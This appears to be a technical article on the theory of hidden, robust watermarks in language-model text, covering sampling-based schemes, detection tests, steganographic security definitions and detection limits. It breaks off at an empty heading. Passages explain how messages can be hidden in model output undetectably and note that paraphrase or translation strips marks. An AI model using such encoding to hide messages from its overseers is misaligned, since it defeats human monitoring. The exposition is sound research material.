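# Theoretical limits on invisible, robust watermarks in generated text

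## How a hidden mark gets into sampled text

A text watermark is a statistical signal that the operator of a language model hides in the model's output during generation. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the operator's secret key can test the text for the signal, with a stated chance of error. In November 2022, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* described a scheme that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had designed while on leave at OpenAI. Two months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) at the University of Maryland released a different design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Their design slightly changes the model's probabilities, whereas Aaronson's leaves them unchanged.

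Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed his method, partly for fear that customers who disliked watermarks would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind did put a scheme, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models in *How Claude’s text watermark works*, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the act has required providers to make synthetic text detectable by machine as far as technically feasible. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri add in *Watermarking* (2026) that a voluntary code of practice asks signatories to mark free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

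There are other ways to recognise machine text. An operator could store every response and search the archive, but answering outsiders' searches could reveal what other customers had been writing. It could also train a classifier to tell human from machine prose, but Aaronson points out that language models are meant to predict what a person would write, so a classifier has fewer differences to detect as models improve. A watermark deliberately adds a difference between machine and human text.

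A useful mark has to meet four demands. The detector should almost never flag text written without the key, and it should usually flag marked text. The mark should be invisible, meaning that it neither harms the writing nor leaves a pattern that outsiders can notice, though formal definitions of invisibility differ a good deal. It should also be robust, so that enough of the signal survives editing. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe such goals as inherently in tension because a stronger signal is easier to detect but harder to hide.

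### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello, world!", which splits into four tokens: "Hello", the comma, "world" with the space before it, and the exclamation mark. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and GPT-2's has 50,257.

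At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The operator's software then draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

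Entropy measures how random the draw is. For a distribution with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Two equally likely tokens give one bit, and two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.88 bits. In an example of Aaronson's, a model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 per cent after the words "The ball rolls down the". If the probability were exactly 99 per cent and one other word had the remaining one per cent, the entropy would be only 0.08 bits.

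### Favouring a keyed half of the vocabulary

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with a crude rule. Before each token, the software feeds the previous token into a hash function, which returns a random-looking number that is always the same for the same input. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model may choose only green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the splits picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536.

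This hard rule damages the text wherever one continuation is far better than the rest. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but half of all possible splits put "Obama" on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore soften the rule by adding a constant, δ, to the logits of green tokens instead of forbidding red ones. This multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green one rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If a red "Obama" has 99 per cent and a green rival has 1 per cent, the rival rises to only about 7 per cent. The soft rule therefore changes the text mainly where more than one token was likely.

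The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, unmarked text of T tokens contains γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score gives the distance of the actual count G from that average, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

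If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should include about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has an excess of 30, so z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.24. On a bell curve, which is an approximation, the chance of a false positive at that score is about 1 in 90,000. An exact calculation with 200 fair coin tosses gives about 1 in 75,000, and the difference matters more for shorter texts and stricter thresholds.

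Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged any text with z above 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They tested the soft rule on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green. Responses of about 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them. Most of the responses it missed had low entropy, and it caught every response among the three quarters with the highest entropy.

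Repetition can distort the count of green tokens. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each distinct pair only once fixes this.

The larger drawback is that the watermark changes the model's probabilities. Suppose the model has two options, token A at 0.7 and token B at 0.3, and δ = 2. When both tokens have the same colour, nothing changes. When only A is green, its probability rises to 0.95. When only B is green, A's probability falls to 0.24. Averaged over keys that colour each token by a fair coin toss, A appears about 65 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

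### Keeping the probabilities and replacing the random draw

Aaronson saw that a mark can avoid this drawback. Software that samples a token already uses a random number, and the operator can replace it with a number computed from the secret key. The function that computes it must be pseudorandom, meaning nobody without the key can feasibly tell its outputs from truly random numbers.

Li and colleagues describe a two-token example that they call a "baby watermark". Suppose token A has probability 0.7 and token B has probability 0.3, and let u be a number between 0 and 1 determined by the key. The sampler chooses A when u is below 0.7 and B otherwise, so u = 0.52 gives A and u = 0.81 gives B. Once the key is fixed, the choice is no longer random. But over all possible keys, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so A comes up exactly 70 per cent of the time.

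The text now depends on the key, and a detector that has the key can check this by recomputing u at every position. In marked text, u is always below 0.7 at the A's and averages 0.35 there, while it averages 0.85 at the B's. In text written without the key, both averages are 0.5. Li and colleagues score the text by counting each A as −1 and each B as +1, multiplying by 2u − 1, and summing over all tokens. The average score per token is zero in unmarked text and 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 here, in marked text, where p is the probability of A. The detector can compute the score without knowing p.

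A real vocabulary requires a rule that can choose among thousands of tokens. Aaronson described his in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Each candidate token i gets its own keyed number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the token's probability. Unlikely tokens are harder to pick because a small pᵢ gives a large exponent, which shrinks rᵢ unless it is close to 1. Suppose A has probability 0.7 and r = 0.6, while B has probability 0.3 and r = 0.9. A scores 0.6^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.48 and B scores 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70, so the software picks B. If B's number were 0.8, B would score about 0.475 and the software would pick A.

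This rule reproduces the model's odds exactly because of a property of waiting times. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of pᵢ. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which add up to one, so the rule picks token i with probability pᵢ. Statisticians call this the Gumbel-max trick because, as *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) explains, it can also be written as adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest sum.

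The tokens the watermark selects tend to have high keyed numbers r, so Aaronson's detector adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over the tokens in the text. The average per token is exactly 1 in unmarked text. It rises to 1.5 in marked text when the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and to about 1.45 when their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

SynthID-Text uses a tournament to choose tokens. With a single round, the software draws two candidates from the model's own distribution, looks up a keyed bit for each, and keeps the one whose bit is 1, settling ties at random. Delbianco and colleagues give the chance that the chosen token's bit is 1 as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that both draws produce the same token. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, C is 0.58 and the chance is 60.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in unmarked text. The deployed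 system uses several rounds. According to Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Claude's mark is a version of the same scheme with undisclosed settings.

### Detection as a test of dependence

Counting green tokens, correlating u with the tokens and summing Aaronson's score all test whether the text depends on the keyed numbers. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this test in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, where the two hypotheses are that the text and the keyed numbers are independent or that they are dependent. With a stricter threshold, the detector wrongly flags independent text less often but misses dependent text more often.

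The randomness in this test comes from the key. Text written without the key is independent of the keyed numbers, however strange the prose, so the false positive rate does not depend on assumptions about how people write, provided the detector handles repetition properly. Classifiers lack this protection, and Aaronson recalled that users got OpenAI's classifier and others to flag parts of the Bible and the American Declaration of Independence as possibly machine-written.

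A positive test result is evidence only that one provider's mark is present. Delbianco and colleagues stress that a negative result does not establish human authorship. The text may come from another provider's model, or editing may have removed the mark.

### Why a single acceptable answer cannot carry a mark

If the model is certain of the next token, the keyed number has no influence on it. In the two-token rule, p = 1 means that every value of u leads to A, and the average score 2p(1 − p) is zero. Aaronson's score fades in the same way as entropy falls:

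| Odds of two tokens | Entropy (bits) | Average score per marked token (unmarked: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

No scheme can avoid the limit in the bottom row. If a prompt has only one acceptable response and the model gives it under every key, marked and unmarked output are the same string. A detector that flags this string for 1 key in 100,000 when a person writes it will flag it for the same fraction of keys when the model writes it.

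When the original model is certain to give one response, a scheme can mark the text only by changing that response. He et al. measure the change by total variation distance, which is the best possible advantage of any test in telling two distributions apart from one sample. Their bound limits the chance of detection in this case to the false positive rate plus this distance. To catch half of such responses, a scheme would have to give a different response about half the time.

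Few texts leave a model no choice of tokens. Even a list of the first 200 prime numbers, Aaronson's example, allows some freedom in spacing and layout, though a standard loop in computer code allows little. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, the typical failures were passages the model had memorised from human writing and templated text, such as a hockey report full of dates and times. A watermark can still be detected in a longer passage with predictable stretches if the rest has enough entropy.

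### Deriving the keyed numbers from the preceding tokens

The detector has only the finished text, so it must recompute the keyed numbers from that text. The numbers also have to change from one position to the next, because a single fixed green list would favour the same words everywhere. Schäfer and colleagues call such a list highly robust but vulnerable to reverse engineering, since anyone with enough samples can see which words the model overuses. The common solution is to hash the secret key together with the last h tokens, where h is small, so that the numbers change whenever those tokens do.

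Each token's keyed numbers come from a hash of the previous h tokens, so changing one token also affects the scores of the next h. Take h = 4 and the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday to discuss the budget", with each word as one token. If an editor changes "Tuesday" to "Monday", five scores become noise. The score at that position is lost because the model never chose "Monday". The scores for "to", "discuss", "the" and "budget" are lost because "Tuesday" was one of the four tokens hashed to produce their keyed numbers, and even a small change to a hash's input produces unrelated numbers.

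In general, a score survives only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all intact. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if someone without the key replaces each token independently with probability q, a share (1 − q)^(h+1) of the scores survives. When q is 0.1, 81 per cent of the scores survive for h = 1 and 59 per cent for h = 4.

Shorter windows lose less to editing but recur more often. Each time a window recurs, so do its keyed numbers, and they bias the model's choices in the same way. This can make the text repetitive and create a pattern that a patient observer could tabulate. It also undermines the guarantee of unchanged odds, which requires fresh numbers at every draw. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) cites a proof that no scheme can be perfectly distortion-free once keyed numbers repeat. SynthID-Text deals with this by leaving repeated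 windows unmarked, as Desyatirikov describes, but this weakens the watermark's signal. In experiments in *WeaveMark* (2026), a shorter window forced the software to skip more tokens, while a longer one made scattered edits more damaging.

Aaronson's prototype scored runs of five tokens, the chosen token and the four before it. His rule of thumb was that if an editor might change one word in every K, the run should be as long as possible but shorter than K. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended windows of two or three tokens for plain hashing. They also proposed a more robust hash that uses the candidate token and just one of the h tokens before it, picked by a pseudorandom rule, so that changing one earlier token affects a given score with probability 1/h. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) later found that with a hash of this kind and a window of four,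 the text was as varied as with plain hashing and a window of one, and the watermark survived machine paraphrasing better.

The detector adds up evidence from many short runs of tokens, so this type of mark can survive inserted words, deleted words and reordered paragraphs as long as most of the runs stay intact. Few runs stay intact if another model paraphrases the text, or if someone has the model write in French and then puts the result through Google Translate. Aaronson told AXRP that he did not know how to defend against either method.

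## What it means for a hidden signal to be invisible

Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one so that nobody suspects the hidden message exists, whereas encryption hides only a message's contents. The definitions of an invisible watermark come from the theory of steganography, which researchers worked out long before anyone watermarked the output of language models.

The standard setting is a problem that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape by letter, but a warden reads everything they send and will put both in solitary confinement if he notices a code. Steganographers call an innocent letter a covertext and a letter with a hidden message a stegotext. In watermarking, the covertext is the original model's output and the stegotext is the marked output. The warden becomes a keyless observer, who sees the text and may query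 the model but lacks the key.

### A distance between two distributions

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it came from the covertext distribution, P_C, or the stegotext distribution, P_S. Cachin measured security by the KL divergence between them:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

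The sum runs over every possible text x. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A system is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) applies the same definition to messages hidden in a language model's text.

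The divergence limits every test the warden could run. Let α be the share of covertexts that he wrongly flags and β the share of stegotexts that he misses. His test turns each text into a yes or a no, and no such processing can increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between his verdicts is also at most ε:

α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε

For a warden who never flags a covertext, α is zero and the inequality becomes β ≥ e^(−ε). With ε = 0.02, he misses at least 98 per cent of stegotexts. Accepting some false alarms helps him only a little. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(ε/2), or 0.1 here, so a warden who flags 5 per cent of covertexts catches at most 15 per cent of stegotexts. These limits hold however much computing power he has, but they loosen if he has more text, because two independent letters have twice the divergence of one.

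### The square-root law

KL divergence adds up over tokens. If each of n tokens adds a divergence d, the whole text has a divergence of nd. To keep the total below ε, a sender must keep d below ε/n, so the signal in each token must get fainter as the text gets longer.

The hidden message shrinks more slowly than d because the divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose a text has n places where the writer can use either form A or form B, and innocent writers use A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Alice and Bob use a shared key to pick a small fraction γ of these places, where Alice writes A for a 0 and B for a 1. Her message is encrypted, so zeros and ones are equally common, and B appears with probability 0.3 + 0.2γ across all n places.

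For small γ, the divergence per place is roughly the square of this shift divided by twice the variance, which is (0.2γ)² / (2 × 0.21), or about 0.095γ². The total over n places stays below ε only if γ is at most √(ε / (0.095n)). The message has nγ bits, so its length cannot exceed √(εn / 0.095).

With ε = 0.02, 10,000 places can hold about 46 bits and a million places about 460, so a hundred times as much text carries only ten times as much message. This is because the warden can count the B's. In 10,000 places, innocent text contains 3,000 B's on average, with a standard deviation of about 46, and Alice's message adds only nine. If she lengthened the message in proportion to the text, the surplus would grow in proportion too, but the random variation would grow only as √n, so the surplus would eventually stand out.

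This is the square-root law of steganography. *Square Root Laws of Steganographic Capacity in the Context of Existing Models* (Fearnley, 2009) argues that such laws are compatible with an older model of hiding capacity by Ross Anderson and Fabien Petitcolas, although the two seem to conflict.

The law limits Alice because her hidden bits split evenly while innocent writing splits 70 to 30. If she could make her choices follow the innocent odds exactly, each place would add zero divergence, and the total would stay at zero for any n. She could then hide up to 0.88 bits, the entropy of each choice, in every place. That is about 8,800 bits in 10,000 places, compared with 46 for the cruder method. A human letter writer doesn't know her own odds, but the software running a language model computes them before every token.

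*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that the number of hidden bits per letter can approach the entropy of the source with perfect security. Its method replaces texts with equally likely ones. If letters are drawn independently, with the same odds each time, AB and BA are equally likely however likely A is, so their order can carry a bit.

A watermark can be invisible if the distribution of watermarked text is very close to the model's own, even if the two are not identical. In *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026) prove that the message can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, n, while the total variation distance for the whole text shrinks to zero. Their encoder must know the distributions for a block of upcoming tokens, and it shares a key with a decoder that knows the model's statistics. In an example where the model always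 chooses between two equally likely tokens from a large vocabulary, their scheme hides half a bit of message and uses half a bit of key per token.

### Writing a message with the model's own odds

Arithmetic coding, a method from data compression, can turn a message into text that follows the model's probabilities exactly. Alice encrypts her message so that it looks like random bits, then reads the bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, say 0.81. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 at every step. A gets the interval from 0 to 0.7, and B gets the interval from 0.7 to 1. Alice writes B because 0.81 lies in B's interval.

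She then divides B's interval in the same proportions. The boundary falls at 0.91, so 0.81 lies in the A part and her next token is A. Two more steps give A and B and shrink the interval to the range from 0.803 to 0.847. Every number in that range begins with the binary digits 110, so Bob learns the first three bits of the encrypted message by repeating the divisions with the same model. A random fraction lands in each interval with a probability equal to the interval's width, so to anyone without the key the text has exactly the model's probabilities.

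A more general description uses a coupling, which is a joint distribution of messages and texts. Encryption makes every message equally likely, and perfect security requires the texts to follow the model's distribution. That leaves the sender free to choose only how messages and texts go together. The information that a text S gives about a message M is

I(M;S) = H(M) + H(S) − H(M,S)

where H stands for entropy. The sender can't change H(M) or H(S), so the most informative choice is the one with the lowest joint entropy, called a minimum entropy coupling. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) states this as a theorem: a perfectly secure encoder gives the receiver the most information if and only if it comes from such a coupling.

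Suppose Alice hides one message bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, in a token that is normally A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The best coupling always writes A for a 0, and for a 1 it writes B 60 per cent of the time and A otherwise. A then appears with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the same as without a message, and the token gives Bob 0.40 bits of information. If Alice drew the token without regard to the message, the warden would see the same probabilities, but Bob would learn nothing.

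These methods are fragile because Bob has to retrace every step. In the arithmetic coding example, Alice sent B, A, A, B. If someone changes the second token to B, Bob ends up between 0.954 and 0.973 and reads 1111 where Alice wrote 110. With a real model, the changed token would also alter the odds of the tokens after it. Bob also needs the prompt, since the odds depend on it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that an earlier steganography scheme for language models required the decoder to have every next-token distribution. A watermark detector that receives only a student's essay does not have them. Zamir later extended the 2023 paper's approach to longer hidden messages, but *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that this extension left robustness to future work.

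### A warden with limited computing power

Perfect security also requires a long key, because Alice needs one fresh bit of shared key for every bit of message to make the message look exactly random. Practical systems stretch a short key into a long pseudorandom sequence, but a warden with unlimited computing power could find the short key by trying every possible key. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) develops a definition, first presented in 2002, that considers only wardens with limited computing time.

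Hopper and colleagues define invisibility through a game. A warden faces a black box that either hides messages with a secret key or draws innocent documents of the same length. He knows the hiding method and can sample innocent documents himself. He also chooses the messages to hide and the conversation that comes before them. After querying the box, he guesses which kind it is. His advantage is the difference between his chance of answering "stegotext" when the box hides messages and his chance of giving that answer when it doesn't. A system's insecurity is the largest advantage any warden can achieve within a given running time and number of queries.

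In their simplest scheme, Alice draws a document from the ordinary distribution and computes a keyed pseudorandom bit from the document and a counter. If this bit equals her message bit, she sends the document. Otherwise, she draws a second document and sends it regardless of its bit. Bob recovers the correct bit from one document with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of the probability that two draws differ, so he takes a majority vote over many documents. With two possible documents of probability 0.7 and 0.3, his chance of recovering the correct bit from one document is 60.5 per cent, the same as for one round of SynthID-Text's tournament.

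If the keyed bits were truly random, each document would keep exactly its original probability of being sent, because any first draw would have an even chance of being sent and any replacement would come from the same distribution. But this works only if the bits are fresh every time. If the counter repeats while A's bit is 1 and B's is 0, a warden who keeps asking Alice to hide a 1 will receive A 91 per cent of the time instead of 70. The definition therefore bars the warden from making the counter repeat, and Alice and Bob have to keep it synchronised or derive it from a long innocent opening.

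Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist, provided that the sender can sample from the distribution of innocent messages and that this distribution has enough entropy. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

A warden may also alter documents. Suppose he can replace each document according to a stated rule but can't drop documents or change their order. If one document is an allowed replacement for everything Alice might send, he can always substitute it, and no information gets through. Otherwise, a scheme can survive the replacements, provided Alice and Bob can both run a program that samples documents. They use their key to generate the same two secret documents, one for a 0 and one for a 1. Alice sends one of them, and Bob checks which could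 have become the document he received. If the wrong one fits by accident at most half the time, 20 repetitions reduce the chance of an error to about one in a million. A hidden signal can therefore be both invisible and robust against this limited warden, but Bob needs the history of the conversation, which a watermark detector normally lacks.

### Four levels of invisibility for language models

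Watermark designers have adapted these ideas into several definitions that differ mainly in how much text the observer sees. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, arrange such guarantees from weak to strong. For text, there are four main levels:

| Level | What must match the original model |
|---|---|
| Each token | The odds of the next token given the text before it, averaged over keys |
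| Each response | The odds of every complete response, averaged over keys |
| Many responses | The odds of every set of n responses written with the same key, averaged over keys |
| Undetectable | Anything that an efficient observer can test with prompts of their own choice |

A scheme that reuses keyed numbers can preserve the odds of each token but change the odds of the whole response. In the two-token rule from the previous section, the software writes A if a keyed number u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. If it uses the same u for two tokens in a row, each token is still A 70 per cent of the time, but the pair is always AA or BB. The original model writes a mixed pair 42 per cent of the time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, note that preserving the exact odds of each token also preserves those of the whole response when different positions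 use independent parts of the key. They also give a two-token scheme that leaves each token's averaged odds unchanged but lets a decoder read one full bit from the pair.

Using a different number at each position solves the problem for a single response. Christ and colleagues describe a scheme whose key is a list of random numbers, one for each position. Each response on its own has exactly the same odds as under the original model, but every response uses the same list. Suppose a prompt leads to a 20-token answer in which every token has odds of 0.7 and 0.3. Two answers from the original model match with probability 0.58^20, about 1 in 54,000. The marked model gives the same answer every time, so an observer can expose the mark by asking twice.

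Deriving the numbers from preceding tokens makes such repeats less obvious. According to Christ and colleagues, Aaronson's scheme is indistinguishable from the original model only if no two texts the observer sees share a substring of a certain length. An observer who chooses the prompts can force the model to produce such overlaps.

*BiMark* (2025) describes n-shot undetectability, a definition by Hu and colleagues that corresponds to the third level. Hu and colleagues achieve it by leaving repeated contexts unmarked, as SynthID-Text does. To protect a set of responses, the software has to keep a record of the contexts used across the whole set.

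Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove that no detectable scheme can preserve the original distribution when someone repeats a prompt under a fixed key. With enough repetitions, an observer can estimate the distribution under that key as precisely as they like. If it matched the original distribution under every key, the text would not depend on the key and no detector could find a mark. Context tracking escapes the theorem only because it stops marking, so a prompt that someone repeats often enough eventually returns unmarked text.

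Wu and colleagues turned the theorem into a test. The tester draws several responses to each of many prompts, scores them and compares the average scores with the original model's. The tester then subtracts the difference that two copies of the original model would show by chance.

In *SIMPLEMARK*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for hidden messages. If the text's distribution under each key exactly matches the original, the text can't carry even one bit. They conclude that a scheme should allow a small, stated deviation under every key, because an attacker faces one key, not an average over keys. Christ and colleagues' definition instead allows the distribution to differ greatly from the original once the key is fixed, as long as nobody can find the difference in a feasible amount of time.

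Their observer can send any prompts, including ones with only one possible answer, choose each prompt based on earlier answers, and query the original model for comparison. Many older steganography schemes did not allow for prompts with only one possible answer, because they needed some randomness in every message. A scheme is undetectable if replacing the original model with the marked one changes every efficient observer's chance of answering "marked" by only a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key gets longer. Christ and colleagues also constructed a scheme that meets this definition if one-way functions exist.

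The restriction to efficient observers is necessary because, as Zhao and colleagues note, no watermark can be undetectable to someone with unlimited computing power. Under this restriction, an undetectable scheme can deviate from the model's probabilities as long as the deviations are too small or too well hidden for an efficient observer to find.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classifies the schemes of Kirchenbauer, Aaronson, Kuditipudi and their colleagues as detectable by this standard. Kirchenbauer's scheme is detectable because it changes the odds of individual tokens, while the other two become detectable when their keyed numbers repeat.

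### Visible marks that do no harm

A watermark can be visible without making the text worse. Suppose a watermark makes a model write "begin" more often than "start" and "large" more often than "big". Each sentence reads as well as before, but anyone who counts the words in a thousand responses will notice the preference.

Perplexity, a common gauge of text quality, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Kim and colleagues show that a KL divergence of d nats per token contributes a factor of e^d to perplexity. If a mark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50 to 60 per cent, d is about 0.02 and the factor is 1.02, which a reader is unlikely to notice. Yet a 200-token response would contain about 120 favoured tokens instead of 100, an excess of nearly three standard deviations. An observer who had worked out which tokens the mark favours could often detect it in a single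 response.

Wu and colleagues compared watermarks on translation and summarisation, with one response to each of 1,000 prompts. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. The unmarked model scored 20.2, while Kirchenbauer's green-list method scored 20.6 at a strength of δ = 0.5 and 17.9 at δ = 2. The summaries had a perplexity of 6.39 without a watermark, 6.52 at δ = 0.5 and 8.37 at δ = 2. The watermark at δ = 0.5 therefore did no measurable harm to translation, though it did change the model's probabilities.

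Most schemes designed to preserve the model's output probabilities scored close to the unmarked model, but one such scheme, ITS-Edit, scored only 18.0 on translation. It takes its keyed numbers from a fixed list, so responses in the same test can share them, which may have kept its errors from averaging out.

Judging responses one at a time can also miss damage. Zhao and colleagues imagine a watermark that makes an image generator produce only high-quality pictures of dogs. Each picture would pass a quality check, but the generator would have lost its variety. Undetectability rules out such losses for any quality measure a computer can evaluate efficiently, including measures of variety, because a drop in the score would reveal the watermark.

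The operator of an undetectable scheme can give up invisibility without lowering the text's quality. Christ and colleagues note that if the operator publishes the key, anyone can run the detector and recognise the marked text. The text remains as good as before by any efficient measure that doesn't depend on the key.

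## How little text is enough to detect a mark

How much text a key holder needs to detect a mark depends mainly on how predictable the model's output is and on how often the detector may wrongly flag human-written text.

### The lowest possible miss rate

He and colleagues treat a whole response as one draw from the model. Let Q(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and let α be the highest false positive rate the operator will accept for any text a person might write. If the mark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys, the detector must miss at least this share of marked responses:

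Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

The sum runs over every possible response x. A person could happen to write x, so the detector may flag x for at most a share α of all keys. The detector catches the marked model writing x only if the model writes x, which has probability Q(x), and the key is one that flags x, which has probability at most α. The chance of both can't exceed the smaller of these two probabilities. Adding up the smaller values over all responses gives the highest possible detection rate, and subtracting that total from one gives the formula.

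In one example, a model has three possible responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The detector can catch at most 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3 of marked responses, so it misses at least a third.

If a model has N equally likely responses to a prompt and the detector's false positive rate is α, the miss rate is at least 1 − Nα. This lower bound falls to zero when Nα reaches one. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector misses at least 99.9 per cent of marked responses to a prompt with 1,000 equally likely answers. With a million answers, or about 20 bits of entropy, the minimum miss rate is zero. Each tenfold cut in α raises the entropy needed to reach that minimum by about 3.3 bits.

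Twenty bits of entropy are enough only if the responses are about equally likely. Suppose a model refuses a request with the same stock sentence half the time, and otherwise picks one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely answers. Its entropy is 21 bits, but a detector with α at one in a million misses almost half of the model's responses, because it can hardly ever flag the stock sentence. The miss rate depends on how much of the model's probability lies in responses that are individually more likely than α.

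He and colleagues also let the operator change the model's probabilities by a total variation distance of up to ε. The best use of this allowance is to move probability from responses above α to responses below α, and each unit moved removes one unit of misses. The minimum miss rate becomes

max(0, Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0) − min(ε, Σ max(α − Q(x), 0)))

The last sum is the room available below α. It is rarely a constraint, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token strings. In the example with 1,000 answers, ε would have to be about 0.499 to detect half the responses. Total variation distance does not measure the quality of the new answers.

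### What the detector has to know

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, had derived the same minimum and described a scheme that reaches it. The operator uses the key to generate the model's random draws. To test a text, the detector reruns the model with the same prompt and key and checks whether it produces that text. A text x written without the key would match for a share Q(x) of keys. If Q(x) is greater than α, such matches would be too frequent, so the detector flags a match only with probability α/Q(x).

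He et al. prove that no choice of keyed numbers can beat this minimum. If the keyed numbers are continuous, some scheme can always reach it. If they have only a few possible values, there may be no such scheme, because the operator cannot split them into shares of the right size.

Rerunning the model requires the model and the prompt, which a detector usually lacks. Huang and colleagues suggest using their scheme to check whether a dataset of prompts and answers came from a particular model, since the dataset contains the prompts. The method also assumes that nobody has edited the text. Li and colleagues write out the likelihood ratio for a sampler whose choices depend only on the key and the model's probabilities. Under this ratio, a single token that the sampler would not have chosen rules out the marked model.

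The scheme can also move this knowledge of the model from the detector into the keyed numbers. He and colleagues show that if the keyed numbers follow the model's own distribution, a fixed rule, such as flagging a text when the keyed number stands for exactly that text, can reach the minimum. The detector then needs no description of the model, but it still needs keyed numbers generated with the model's probabilities. *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical version of their method, which uses a surrogate language model so that detection requires neither the original model nor the prompt.

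Huang and colleagues calculated how many more watermarked texts a detector misses when the scheme is designed without knowledge of the model. In the best such design, the key selects a random share α of all possible texts, and the encoder steers the model towards one of these texts whenever the prompt allows it. Suppose there are a million equally likely responses and α is one in a million. The chance that the key selects none of them is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the detector misses 37 per cent of responses, while one designed with knowledge of the model would miss none. For small α, this loss of about 1/e is the worst case.

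Just 3.3 more bits of randomness brings the number of equally likely responses to ten million and lowers the miss rate to about 1 in 22,000.

However, the proof shows only that a suitable way of steering exists, not how to compute it. An encoder that searched for one of the chosen texts by drawing responses at random would need about a million draws per answer. He et al. likewise describe their results as mainly existence results about whole responses, whereas a language model has to choose its tokens one at a time.

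### How much evidence each token supplies

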